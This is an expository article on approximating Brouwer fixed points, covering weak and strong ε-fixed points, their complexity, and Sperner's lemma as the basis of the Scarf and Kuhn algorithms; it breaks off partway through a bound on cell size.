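# Computing Almost Fixed Points: Weak Approximation, PPAD, and the Algorithms of Scarf and Kuhn

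## Continuous maps on a simplex and Brouwer's theorem

A fixed point of a map F is a point x such that F(x) = x. A simplex is a line segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart. Every continuous map from a simplex to itself has at least one fixed point. This is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which dates from 1911. Economists use it to prove that markets have equilibrium prices, and game theorists use it to prove that games have equilibria.

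The theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists. Its standard proofs give no method for finding one, and for many maps no computer could print one exactly. A computer can still find a point that the map moves only slightly, and the economist Herbert Scarf published the first general algorithm for doing so in 1967.

### The simplex, distance and the Lipschitz constant

The unit simplex of dimension d is the set of vectors with d + 1 non-negative coordinates, numbered 0 to d, that sum to 1. For d = 1 it is a segment, and the first coordinate, a number between 0 and 1, determines the point because the second is 1 minus the first. For d = 2 it is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The centre of the triangle is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and along each side one coordinate is 0. Since the coordinates always sum to 1, a map from the simplex to itself must lower at least one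 coordinate of any point it moves.

We write |x − y| for the largest difference between x and y in any single coordinate. For example, the point (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) is at distance 1/6 from the centre of the triangle. Kawai (2026), in *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*, measures distance the same way, but *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses the root mean square of the coordinate differences. If two points differ in only one of n coordinates, this makes the distance between them smaller by a factor of √n. The same ε can therefore be a stricter requirement in one paper than in another.

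A map F is continuous if, for every point x and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that F(y) lies within ε of F(x) whenever y lies within δ of x. On a simplex one δ serves for all points x at once. The definition puts no limit on how small δ may have to be, and an algorithm needs such a limit. A Lipschitz constant provides it. This is a number L with

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y,

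so that F never stretches a distance by more than the factor L, and δ = ε/L will always do (with a strict inequality in the choice of y). Not every continuous map has one. The square root maps the interval [0, 1] continuously to itself, but it sends 0 to 0 and a small number h to √h, which stretches the distance between them by 1/√h, and that factor grows without bound as h shrinks.

### The theorem and its one-dimensional case

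By Brouwer's theorem, if F is a continuous map from the unit simplex to itself, then the simplex contains a point x* with F(x*) = x*.

A drawing nearly proves Brouwer's theorem for a segment. Let F be a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself, and draw its graph in the unit square along with the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The graph starts on or above the diagonal because F(0) ≥ 0, and ends on or below it because F(1) ≤ 1. Since the graph is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there F(x) = x. Nachbar (2022), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, makes this rigorous by applying the intermediate value theorem to F(x) − x, which is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1.

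The same argument fails one dimension up, and Nachbar gives a geometric reason. The graph of a map from a square to itself is a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional cube, and the counterpart of the diagonal is a two-dimensional plane in that cube. Although a line can cut a square in two, a plane cannot cut a four-dimensional cube in two, just as a line cannot cut an ordinary cube in two, so the graph could conceivably wind around the plane without touching it. Brouwer's theorem rules this out, but the proof needs a different argument.

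Nachbar also shows by small examples what happens without each of the conditions:

- On the interval from 0 up to but not including 1, the map (x + 1)/2 pushes every point to the right. The only point it could fix is the missing endpoint.
- On [0, 1], the map that sends every x below 1/2 to 1 and every other x to 0 jumps over the diagonal.
- On a disc with a hole in the middle, a half turn is continuous and moves every point.

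The theorem does not determine how many fixed points a map has. The map F(x) = x fixes every point, and Nachbar's cubic −6x³ + 9x² − 3x + 4/9 has exactly two fixed points in [0, 1], at 1/6 and 2/3.

Logicians have identified the nonconstructive step in Brouwer's theorem. Kawai proves, in a weak formal system with intuitionistic logic, that for every k some point of the simplex lies at distance less than 2^(−k) from its image. In this system, a proof that something exists must include a way to produce it. Brouwer's theorem itself is equivalent, over the same system, to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree that branches at most two ways at each node contains an infinite path. The lemma gives no general rule for choosing a branch, since no finite inspection of the tree reveals which of two branches goes on for ever.

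### Fixed points with no exact finite form

Even when algebra determines a fixed point exactly, a computer may not be able to write it out as a fraction or a finite decimal. For example, the function F(x) = 1/(1 + x) on [0, 1] maps fractions to fractions. A fixed point must satisfy x(1 + x) = 1, or x² + x − 1 = 0, and the only solution in the interval is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Since √5 is irrational, no fraction equals this number, and its decimal expansion neither ends nor repeats.

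Applying F repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8, 8/13 and so on. None of these numbers is fixed, but they converge to the fixed point, and F moves 8/13 by only 1/273.

Here one can at least write the fixed point using a square root. The function F(x) = (x⁵ + 2)/4 also maps [0, 1] to itself, but its fixed point there, near 0.5085, solves x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0 and cannot be written using integers, the four arithmetic operations and roots.

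Applying a map repeatedly does not always lead to a fixed point either. The map F(x) = 1 − x has the fixed point 1/2, but starting from 0 it produces 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. If a map has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the iterates converge to a unique fixed point; Nachbar proves this as the contraction mapping theorem. Brouwer's theorem covers far more maps than these, and the others need a different procedure.

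### Games and markets

*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) considers finite games, in which each player has a finite set of pure strategies and every combination of choices, one per player, determines a payment to each player. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. If a player has d + 1 pure strategies, a mixed strategy consists of d + 1 non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so it is a point of the d-dimensional unit simplex. A strategy profile contains one mixed strategy for each player. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payments over all combinations of choices, each weighted by the product of the players' probabilities for those choices.

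A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. To test a profile, it is enough to check switches to pure strategies, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its pure strategies.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; the first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first player's expected winnings are 2q − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. If q is not 1/2, the first player prefers one face, and the second could then exploit this by showing the other. The same holds with the roles reversed. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2.

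Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. One of his proofs uses a continuous map on mixed-strategy profiles that shifts each player's probability towards strategies with a better payoff, so its fixed points are exactly the profiles where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a market, prices scaled to sum to 1 form a point of a simplex. A map that raises the relative price of goods in short supply leaves prices unchanged exactly when demand equals supply for every good with a positive price and does not exceed supply for any good with a price of zero.

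Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium in rational probabilities. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) points out that games with three or more players may have only irrational equilibria, just as the map 1/(1 + x) has only an irrational fixed point on [0, 1].

The profiles of matching pennies are pairs of probabilities, so they form a square rather than a simplex. A simplex, a cube and any other polytope (a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities) are interchangeable as domains for Brouwer's theorem, and Etessami and Yannakakis show that this is also true for computation. They enclose the polytope in a large box or simplex, map the enclosing shape continuously onto the polytope while leaving the polytope's own points where they are, and then apply F. The combined map sends every point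 outside the polytope into it, so its fixed points are those of F. Shifting and rescaling turn the enclosing shape into the unit cube or the unit simplex.

### Search problems, P and NP

A search problem gives each instance a set of acceptable answers, and solving the instance means finding any one of them. Here, an instance is a continuous map and a tolerance ε, and an answer is any point that the map moves by less than ε. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, calls a search problem total if every instance has an answer. Brouwer's theorem implies that the problem here is total.

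The size of an instance is the number of bits needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on instances of n bits never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, whereas trying all strings of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰ steps.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Researchers on fixed points also work with the corresponding classes of search problems. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference between P and NP with a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve although a completed grid takes seconds to check. They write that whether P equals NP is still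 unsettled after 55 years and that most computer scientists expect the two to differ. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses announced solutions to two other prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, but reports none for P versus NP.

The tolerance ε is part of the instance, so its length counts toward the input size too. The usual convention, which Etessami and Yannakakis follow, is to write a rational number as a numerator and a denominator in binary. For ε = 2^(−k), the numerator is 1 and the denominator is a 1 followed by k zeros, so ε takes about k bits to write. A polynomial-time algorithm may therefore take a number of steps polynomial in k = log₂(1/ε). An algorithm that takes 1/ε = 2^k steps is exponential in k.

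Suppose that k = 50 and the aim is to come within 2^(−50) of a fixed point of F on the segment [0, 1]. Testing points at that spacing from one end to the other could take more than 10¹⁵ evaluations, while bisection takes 50. Each step of bisection evaluates F at the midpoint m and keeps the right half if F(m) > m and the left half otherwise. By the argument with the diagonal, the remaining half always contains a fixed point. A triangle has no equally simple test for which half to discard.

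### Black boxes and circuits

The difficulty of the search also depends on how the map is given. A map is a black box if an algorithm can submit a point x and receive F(x) but cannot see how the value is produced. The natural measure of difficulty is then the number of evaluations. Finitely many values place almost no constraint on a continuous map between the evaluated points, so a black-box algorithm also needs a Lipschitz constant or a similar bound.

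The alternative is an explicit description, either a formula or an arithmetic circuit. A circuit is a list of elementary operations whose inputs are coordinates of x, constants or earlier results. For example, 1/(1 + x) can be computed with one addition and one division. Etessami and Yannakakis allow rational constants, the four arithmetic operations, maximum and minimum. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026), a study of automated bidding in auctions, uses the same format. The length of the circuit counts towards the size of the instance.

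A short circuit can still produce very long numbers. If its first operation squares 1/2 and each later one squares the previous result, thirty operations yield a fraction whose denominator has more than a billion binary digits. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore requires both a short circuit and values of F that can be computed in polynomial time.

Results about black-box maps do not automatically carry over to explicit maps. Lower bounds on the number of evaluations a black-box algorithm needs require no assumptions about P and NP, but their proofs depend on the algorithm having no access to F except by evaluating it. Yannakakis calls this restriction severe. Nash's map for a game, for example, is an explicit formula in the payoffs, which an algorithm for finding equilibria can use.

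## Almost fixed points and points near a fixed point

An algorithm that cannot output an exact fixed point can instead look for a point that the map hardly moves, or for a point close to a true fixed point. These tasks differ because a point that the map hardly moves can still be far from every fixed point in the simplex.

### The two definitions

Let F be a continuous map from the unit simplex to itself, and let ε be a positive number. The residual of a point x is |F(x) − x|, the largest amount by which F changes any coordinate of x.

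- A weak ε-fixed point is a point x of the simplex with |F(x) − x| < ε.
- A strong ε-fixed point is a point x of the simplex for which some true fixed point x* satisfies |x − x*| < ε.

If the map has several fixed points, x only needs to be close to any one of them. Etessami and Yannakakis, who use these names, also require x to have rational coordinates, so that a computer can output it.

Yannakakis also calls weak approximation the "almost" problem and strong approximation the "near" problem. In numerical analysis, a weak fixed point meets the residual criterion and a strong one meets the absolute criterion. *Selected Fixed Point Problems and Algorithms* (Booniasirivat, Sikorski and Xiong, 2007) and *Circumscribed ellipsoid algorithm for fixed-point problems* (Boonyasiriwat, Sikorski and Tsay, 2011) use these terms with Euclidean distance. *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous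 functions* (2025) calls a weak fixed point an "ε-fixed point" and requires a residual of "at most ε" instead of "less than ε". This difference is harmless, because a point with residual at most ε/2 has residual below ε.

For discontinuous functions, the weak definition can be the only usable one. Consider the function on [0, 1] that adds 0.005 to every x below 1/2 and subtracts 0.005 from every other x. It has no fixed point, and therefore no strong ε-fixed point for any ε, yet it moves every point by only 0.005. *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions* cites a theorem by Klee that covers such cases. If every point of the domain has a neighbourhood whose image has diameter at most ε, then for every ε′ larger than ε, some point has residual at most ε′. Here the jump at 1/2 has size 0.01, so by Klee's theorem some point has residual at most, say, 0.011.

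Weak ε-fixed points are also easier to check. To test whether x is one, we compute F(x) and compare it with x, coordinate by coordinate. This kind of test doesn't work in general for strong ε-fixed points, because F(x) alone doesn't determine how far x is from the nearest fixed point.

### A small residual far from the only fixed point

The map F(x) = x + 0.001(1 − x) on [0, 1] moves every point a thousandth of the way towards 1, so its only fixed point is 1. Since F(0) = 0.001, the point 0 has residual 0.001. It is therefore a weak ε-fixed point for every ε above 0.001, even though it is as far from the fixed point as the interval allows.

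The residual of any other x is 0.001 · (1 − x). With a tolerance of 0.002, every point of the interval is therefore a weak fixed point, and an algorithm could answer correctly without evaluating F. But a point is within 0.01 of the fixed point only if its residual is below 0.00001.

This map is a straight line with a single fixed point, and it never increases the distance between two points. The only difficulty is that its graph runs very close to the diagonal over the whole interval, so F(x) can be close to x even when x is far from the fixed point.

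### Why strong implies weak

Conversely, for any continuous function F, a point close enough to a fixed point is an almost fixed point. If x is close to a fixed point x*, then F(x) is close to F(x*) = x* by continuity, so x and F(x) are close to each other.

Etessami and Yannakakis make this exact as follows. Given ε, choose δ so that |F(x) − F(y)| < ε/2 whenever |x − y| < δ, and let ε′ be the smaller of ε/2 and δ. Now let x be a strong ε′-fixed point, and let x* be a fixed point within ε′ of it. Then

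|F(x) − x| ≤ |F(x) − F(x*)| + |F(x*) − x*| + |x* − x| < ε/2 + 0 + ε/2 = ε.

The first term is below ε/2 because x lies within δ of x*. The second is zero because x* is a fixed point, and the third is below ε/2 by the choice of ε′. So every strong ε′-fixed point is a weak ε-fixed point. If F has a Lipschitz constant L, the same inequality gives the simpler bound

|F(x) − x| ≤ (L + 1) · |x − x*|,

and ε′ = ε/(L + 1) is small enough.

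An algorithm for strong approximation therefore also solves the weak problem when run with tolerance ε′ instead of ε. This is a polynomial-time reduction only if ε′ can be written in polynomially many bits. Etessami and Yannakakis call a family of maps polynomially continuous if, for every map in the family and every ε, some suitable δ has length polynomial in the combined length of the map's description and ε. A Lipschitz constant L as large as 2 to a polynomial in the input size is acceptable, since dividing ε by L + 1 adds only about log₂(L + 1) bits.

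The square root map on [0, 1] has no Lipschitz constant, but it passes this test too. Two points closer than ε² have square roots closer than ε, so δ = ε² works, and it takes about twice as many bits to write as ε.

By contrast, the map that takes twenty square roots in a row has a very short description but sends 2^(−1000) to about 0.9993. So 2^(−1000) is extremely close to the fixed point 0, but its residual is almost 1. Near 0, the map moves a point by less than 1/2 only if the point is smaller than roughly 2^(−1,000,000). With n square roots, the number of bits in δ grows like 2^n. Strong still implies weak for each map in this family, but the required δ has too many bits for a polynomial-time reduction.

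Etessami and Yannakakis explain that, for the well-behaved maps in most applications, a method for strong approximation yields one for weak approximation. The names "strong" and "weak" come from this implication.

### The converse for contractions

A small residual does guarantee closeness to a fixed point if F is a contraction. Suppose that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ β · |x − y| for all x and y, with β < 1. By the contraction mapping theorem F has exactly one fixed point x*. For any point x,

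|x − x*| ≤ |x − F(x)| + |F(x) − F(x*)| ≤ |x − F(x)| + β · |x − x*|.

Subtracting β · |x − x*| from both sides and dividing by 1 − β gives

|x − x*| ≤ |F(x) − x| / (1 − β).

To find a strong ε-fixed point of a contraction, it is therefore enough to find a weak fixed point with tolerance ε(1 − β).

The map x + 0.001 · (1 − x) shows that no better general bound of this form exists. It multiplies every distance by 0.999, so β = 0.999 and 1 − β = 0.001. Its residual at x is 0.001 · (1 − x), and the bound is

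0.001 · (1 − x) / 0.001 = 1 − x,

exactly the distance from x to the fixed point. The bound and the distance agree at every point of the interval, including 0, where both are 1.

Booniasirivat and colleagues call 1/(1 − β) the condition number of the problem, meaning the factor by which small errors can grow in the answer. For contractions measured in Euclidean distance they also obtain something sharper from the same evaluation of F. The fixed point satisfies |F(x) − x*| ≤ β · |x − x*|, and the points that satisfy this inequality form a ball with centre

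x + (F(x) − x) / (1 − β²)

and radius β/(1 − β²) times the residual. The centre of the ball is a better answer than x, because its guaranteed error is only β/(1 + β) of the earlier bound, a little under half. For the example map and the point x = 0, the ball is the interval from about 0.0005 to 1. The true fixed point is at its right-hand end, so even this sharper estimate leaves nearly the whole interval open.

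Booniasirivat and colleagues use a version of the example with more coordinates, f(x) = ρx + (1 − ρ)s, as their first test problem. Its only fixed point is the vector s. They compared two methods for finding a point within 10^(−6) of s in five dimensions. Applying f repeatedly took 12,531 steps for ρ = 0.999 and 12,536,780 steps for ρ = 0.999999. Their ellipsoid method, which encloses the fixed point in a sequence of shrinking ellipsoids, took 311 and 304 steps. They warn that when the goal is a point within ε of the fixed point, stopping as soon as the residual falls below ε may end the run too early.

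Etessami and Yannakakis call a family of maps polynomially contracting if 1 − β is always at least 2^(−q), where q is a polynomial in the size of the instance. The tolerance ε(1 − β) then needs at most about q more bits than ε, so strong approximation reduces to weak approximation in polynomial time. An efficient method for the weak problem would therefore give one for the strong problem, but the reduction does not supply such a method. Repeatedly applying the map can be too slow, because the number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − β), which can be exponential in the size of the instance.

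Whether a map is a contraction can depend on how one measures distance. Let F turn a disc by 45 degrees about its centre (0, 0) and shrink it by a factor of 0.8. F is a contraction in Euclidean distance, with β = 0.8. But F sends the point (0.5, 0.5) to about (0, 0.566), so the largest coordinate difference from the centre grows from 0.5 to 0.566. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore convert between the two measures. In n coordinates, the Euclidean length of a vector is at most √n times its largest coordinate, so a tolerance of ε(1 − β)/√n on the largest coordinate of the residual is enough.

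At β = 1 the bound disappears. Rotating the unit disc about its centre by 0.001 radians preserves Euclidean distances and moves each point by at most 0.001, but only the centre is fixed.

### Scarf's remark and Anderson's theorems

Most maps to which Brouwer's theorem applies are not contractions. For these, two statements in the older literature appear to contradict each other.

*The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping* (Scarf, 1967) gives a method for finding a weak ε-fixed point for any ε. Etessami and Yannakakis report Scarf's remark that going from weak to strong approximation is non-constructive for general maps. *"Almost" implies "near"* (Anderson, 1986) sets up a formal language for saying that an object almost satisfies a property, and proves that such an object lies near one that satisfies the property exactly. Its examples include commuting matrices, differential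 equations, competitive equilibria and Brouwer fixed points. In the fixed-point case, for every continuous map F and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every weak δ-fixed point of F is a strong ε-fixed point. According to Etessami and Yannakakis, Anderson credits this fact to earlier work and adds that δ is proportional to ε for a class of smooth maps.

Both statements are correct. Their proofs use the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, by which every infinite sequence of points in a simplex has a subsequence that converges to a point of the simplex.

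Scarf's remark concerns the step from approximations to an exact fixed point. Running his method with tolerances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … gives points x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and some subsequence of these converges to a point x*. Since the residuals shrink to 0 and F is continuous, x* has residual 0 and is a fixed point. This proves Brouwer's theorem but does not locate x*. The first thousand points may alternate between two distant regions of the simplex, and all later points may stay in one of them, or in a third. Finitely many terms never determine which subsequence converges. Weak König's lemma involves the same kind of choice.

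To show that δ exists, fix F and ε and suppose that no δ works. Then for every positive whole number k there is a point y_k whose residual is below 1/k and whose distance from every fixed point is at least ε. Some subsequence of these points converges to a point y. By continuity the residual of y is 0, so y is a fixed point. But then some y_k lie within ε of y, contradicting the choice of the y_k.

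The argument shows that a suitable δ exists but gives no value for it. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Fixed Points of Algebraic Functions* (Etessami, 2008) therefore calls the fact non-constructive. The largest possible δ is the smallest residual among all points at distance ε or more from the fixed points. Computing it directly requires knowing where the fixed points are.

If a map F on [0, 1] is smooth, its residual near a fixed point x* is approximately |F′(x*) − 1| times the distance from x*. If the slope F′(x*) is not 1, then δ is proportional to ε for small ε. In the example with η = 0.001, the slope is 0.999 and δ = 0.001 · ε. The map x − x² has slope 1 at its only fixed point, 0. Its residual at distance ε is ε², so δ can be at most ε².

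### One map, all maps and a family of maps

Etessami and Yannakakis resolve the contradiction by observing that the two statements keep different things fixed. Scarf's remark is about algorithms that treat F as a black box and must work for every continuous map. Such an algorithm cannot determine the right δ, because δ depends on the behaviour of F everywhere in the simplex. With a known Lipschitz constant, finitely many evaluations are enough for weak approximation but still not, in general, for strong approximation.

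Anderson's theorems concern a single map, or a single instance in the language of search problems. Once F and ε are fixed, δ is a constant that one could in principle write into a program in advance. The theorems hold however small δ is.

*Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* makes a similar distinction in logic. It explains that earlier work linking Brouwer's theorem with weak König's lemma essentially measures how complex the fixed points themselves are, and that finding a fixed point when given the function is a separate question.

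Complexity theory concerns a family of maps, one for each instance of a problem. The algorithm receives an explicit description of the map, so limits on black-box algorithms do not apply. But there are infinitely many instances, so δ is no longer a constant. The important question is how quickly δ shrinks as the description of the map grows.

A family built from repeated squaring shows how quickly this can happen. For points (x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) with all coordinates between 0 and 1, the map F replaces x₀ by the larger of 0 and x₀ − xₙ, and every other coordinate xᵢ by xᵢ₋₁². At a fixed point, each coordinate after x₀ is therefore the square of the one before it, and x₀ or xₙ is 0. Either way, all coordinates must be 0, so the only fixed point is (0, 0, …, 0). Describing and evaluating F each take about n operations, and its Lipschitz constant is 2 for every n.

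Let n = 20 and consider the point whose first ten coordinates are

1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, …, 2^(−512)

and whose other eleven coordinates are 0. Each of the first ten coordinates after 1/2 is already the square of its predecessor, and since x₂₀ = 0, F leaves x₀ at 1/2. The only coordinate that changes is x₁₀, which goes from 0 to the square of 2^(−512), or 2^(−1024). The residual is smaller than any error one could meet in practice, and the point is at distance 1/2 from the only fixed point.

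If we continue the squares up to x₁₉ and leave only x₂₀ at 0, the residual is 2^(−1,048,576) and the distance is still 1/2. For general n, δ must be at most 2^(−2^n) to force a point to within 1/2 of the fixed point. Writing down such a δ takes about 2^n bits, although the map has a description of length about n. Anderson's statement holds for every map in the family, but no tolerance of polynomial length guarantees that a weak fixed point is also a strong one.

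In this family the fixed point is obvious, so nobody needs a weak approximation to find it. The fixed points of Nash's function are not obvious, and for some games its almost fixed points also lie far from every equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore insist on distinguishing almost fixed points from points near a fixed point. Confusing the two could lead to an invalid proof that comparing a sum of square roots with an integer is in NP, which was a long-standing open question when they wrote.

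### The weak notion depends on the function

A search problem usually starts with quantities of interest, such as equilibrium prices or probabilities, and one then chooses a function whose fixed points are those quantities. Different functions can have the same fixed points. A strong approximation is a point close to a solution, so the choice among these functions doesn't affect which points are strong approximations, but it can affect which points are weak approximations.

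Any map F can serve as an illustration. For a number η between 0 and 1, define

G(x) = x + η(F(x) − x),

which moves each point only a fraction η of the way towards F(x). G also maps the simplex to itself, and it has the same fixed points as F, but all its residuals are smaller by the factor η. Since no coordinate can change by more than 1 under F, no residual of G exceeds η. By choosing η below ε, one can make every point of the simplex a weak ε-fixed point without changing the solutions at all.

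The example with η = 0.001 arises in this way from the constant map F(x) = 1 on [0, 1]. Under the constant map, the residual of x is 1 − x, the distance from x to the solution, so weak and strong approximation coincide. Under the damped map, the residual is a thousandth of that distance.

A statement about weak approximation must therefore specify the function as well as the problem. For games, the function is usually Nash's, but Etessami and Yannakakis point out that other functions also have exactly the Nash equilibria as their fixed points. Weak fixed points of Nash's function correspond to strategy profiles in which players have little to gain by deviating. Etessami notes that Scarf implicitly argued in 1973 that weak approximations are good enough for many applications in economics.

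In other problems the function is only a tool, and a small residual has no independent meaning. Etessami and Yannakakis give branching processes as an example. These are models of a population in which each individual independently leaves a random number of offspring, and the usual question is how likely the population is to die out. Suppose that each individual leaves no offspring with probability 1/2 and two offspring with probability 1/2. If x is the probability that the descendants of one individual eventually die out, then both offspring's lines die out with probability x², so

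x = 1/2 + x²/2.

The equation x = F(x), with F(x) = 1/2 + x²/2, simplifies to (x − 1)² = 0. Its only solution is x = 1, so extinction is certain. But F(0.9) = 0.905, a residual of 0.005. Someone who accepted 0.9 as the extinction probability would conclude that the population has a one in ten chance of surviving for ever.

Moderately small residuals are easy to reach in such problems. Yannakakis starts from 0 in all n coordinates and applies F repeatedly. In a branching process, the coordinates never decrease and never exceed 1. Each step from a point with residual above ε raises some coordinate by more than ε, and the coordinates can rise by at most n in total, so the residual is at most ε after at most n/ε steps. In the example above, with ε = 0.005, the bound is 200 steps, but 16 are enough. They reach about 0.904, which is the probability that the population dies out within 16 generations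 and is still almost 0.1 away from the extinction probability.

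## Labelled subdivisions and Sperner's lemma

One can find a weak ε-fixed point with a finite number of evaluations of the map. First, cut the simplex into small cells and label each vertex with a coordinate that the map does not increase there. Sperner's lemma guarantees that some cell has all d + 1 labels on its vertices. If the cells are small enough, every point of that cell is a weak ε-fixed point.

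### Cutting the simplex into cells

A subdivision of a simplex is a finite collection of smaller simplices, called cells, that together fill it. Two cells may meet only in a common face, such as a vertex or an entire edge.

In *Fixed point theory*, Border gives an example that breaks this rule. Let P be a point on the side AB of a triangle ABC, and let Q be a point between C and P. The triangles ACP, BCQ and BQP fill ABC, but ACP and BCQ share only the segment CQ, which is part of the side CP. Drawing a line from A to Q splits ACP in two and repairs the subdivision.

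The simplest subdivision of a triangle is a regular grid. Its vertices are the points whose coordinates are all multiples of 1/N, and lines through them parallel to the sides cut the triangle into N² triangular cells. Two points in the same cell differ by at most 1/N in any coordinate, so each cell has diameter δ = 1/N. Similar grids exist in every dimension d, with N^d cells. Border also describes barycentric subdivision, which joins the centre of each cell to the centres of its faces. Repeating this makes the cells as small as desired.

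### The labelling rule

Etessami and Yannakakis label each vertex v with the smallest i for which F(v)ᵢ < vᵢ. Such an i exists unless v is a fixed point, because the coordinates of v and of F(v) both sum to 1. An algorithm that reaches a fixed vertex can stop, but the proof needs a label for every vertex, so a fixed vertex is labelled with the smallest i that maximizes vᵢ.

A vertex on the face where coordinate j is 0 never gets the label j, because the map cannot lower a coordinate that is already 0 and the largest coordinate of a fixed vertex is positive. So the corner of the simplex where coordinate i equals 1 has the label i, and only the labels i and j occur on the edge between corners i and j.

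*Some Combinatorial Lemmas in Topology* (Kuhn, 1960) uses a slightly different rule that needs no exception for fixed vertices. It labels each vertex v with the smallest i for which vᵢ is positive and F(v)ᵢ ≤ vᵢ. Such an i always exists, because if F raised every positive coordinate of v, the coordinates of F(v) would sum to more than 1.

As an example of Etessami and Yannakakis's rule, let F send every point of the triangle to the centre (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and take the grid with N = 2. It has six vertices:

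| Vertex | Coordinates that F lowers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0 and 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The grid has four cells, one at each corner and one in the middle. Only the cell at the corner (0, 0, 1) has all three labels.

### Sperner's lemma for a triangle

Sperner's lemma dates from 1928. Suppose that every vertex of a subdivided d-dimensional simplex has a label from 0 to d, and that no vertex on the face where coordinate j is 0 has the label j. Then the number of fully labelled cells is odd, so there is at least one. The labels need not come from a map, and interior vertices can have any of these labels.

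*Rental Harmony* (Su, 1999), an article on how housemates can divide the rent, explains the proof by comparing the simplex to a house. For a triangle, the cells are the rooms, and every edge whose ends are labelled 0 and 1 is a door. The proof counts the doors in two ways.

The first count goes from room to room and adds up the doors of each:

- A room with the labels 0, 1 and 2 has one door.
- A room with the labels 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 has two doors.
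- Any other room lacks the label 0 or the label 1, so it has no doors.

The total is therefore odd exactly when the number of fully labelled rooms is odd.

The second count is by door. An inner door belongs to two rooms and adds 2 to the total, while an outer door adds 1. The total is therefore odd exactly when the number of outer doors is odd. All outer doors are on the side where coordinate 2 is 0, because each of the other sides lacks the label 0 or the label 1. Along this side every label is 0 or 1, with 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the label changes an odd number of times, and each change is a door. The number of outer doors is therefore odd, and so is the number of fully labelled rooms.

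In the example with four cells, the room at (0, 1, 0) and the middle room have two doors each, the room at (0, 0, 1) has one, and the room at (1, 0, 0) has none. The total is 5 because the two inner doors are each counted twice and the one outer door is counted once. De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues (2017), in *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg*, reduce the proof to the observation that a house with an odd number of openings to the outside must have a room with an odd number of openings.

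The count also shows why cells must share whole faces. In Border's faulty subdivision, if A, B and C have the labels 0, 1 and 2, P has 0 and Q has 1, the condition on the sides holds. But the three triangles have the labels (0, 2, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0), so none is fully labelled. The edge PQ is a door of BQP, but it is not an edge of the triangle on its other side. Adding the line from A to Q creates the triangle ACQ, which has the labels 0, 2 and 1 and so is fully labelled.

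### Higher dimensions

The proof is by induction on d. The argument about label changes along a segment proves the case d = 1. Now assume the lemma for dimension d − 1. In dimension d, a door is a cell's face whose d vertices carry the labels 0 to d − 1. In a tetrahedron, for example, the doors are small triangles with the labels 0, 1 and 2.

A fully labelled cell has exactly one door, opposite the vertex with the label d. If a cell has all the labels from 0 to d − 1 but not d, one label occurs twice. Leaving out either of the two vertices with this label gives a door, so the cell has two doors. All other cells have none.

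For any j below d, the label j does not occur on the face where coordinate j is 0, so no outer door can lie on that face. All outer doors therefore lie on the face where coordinate d is 0. This face is a subdivided simplex of dimension d − 1, and its labels satisfy the condition of the lemma. Its fully labelled cells are exactly the outer doors, so by assumption their number is odd.

Let C be the number of fully labelled cells, A the number of cells with two doors, I the number of inner doors and B the number of outer doors. Counting by rooms and by doors gives

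C + 2A = 2I + B.

Since B is odd, C is odd too.

The equation does not give the locations of the fully labelled cells. One can always find them by labelling every vertex and inspecting every cell, but walking from room to room through the doors usually avoids most of this work. Kuhn's algorithm is based on such a walk. Scarf's algorithm replaces the cells with primitive sets.

### How small the cells must be

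Let ε be the tolerance. Etessami and Yannakakis set ε″ = ε/(2(d + 1)) and choose cells of diameter δ ≤ ε″ on which F varies by less than ε″. Since F is continuous on the whole simplex, small enough cells satisfy both conditions.

Let y be any point of a fully labelled cell. For each coordinate i, the cell has a vertex v with the label i, and F(v)ᵢ ≤ vᵢ. Then

F(y)ᵢ − yᵢ = (F(y)ᵢ − F(v)ᵢ) + (F(v)ᵢ − vᵢ) + (vᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ ε″ + 0 + δ.

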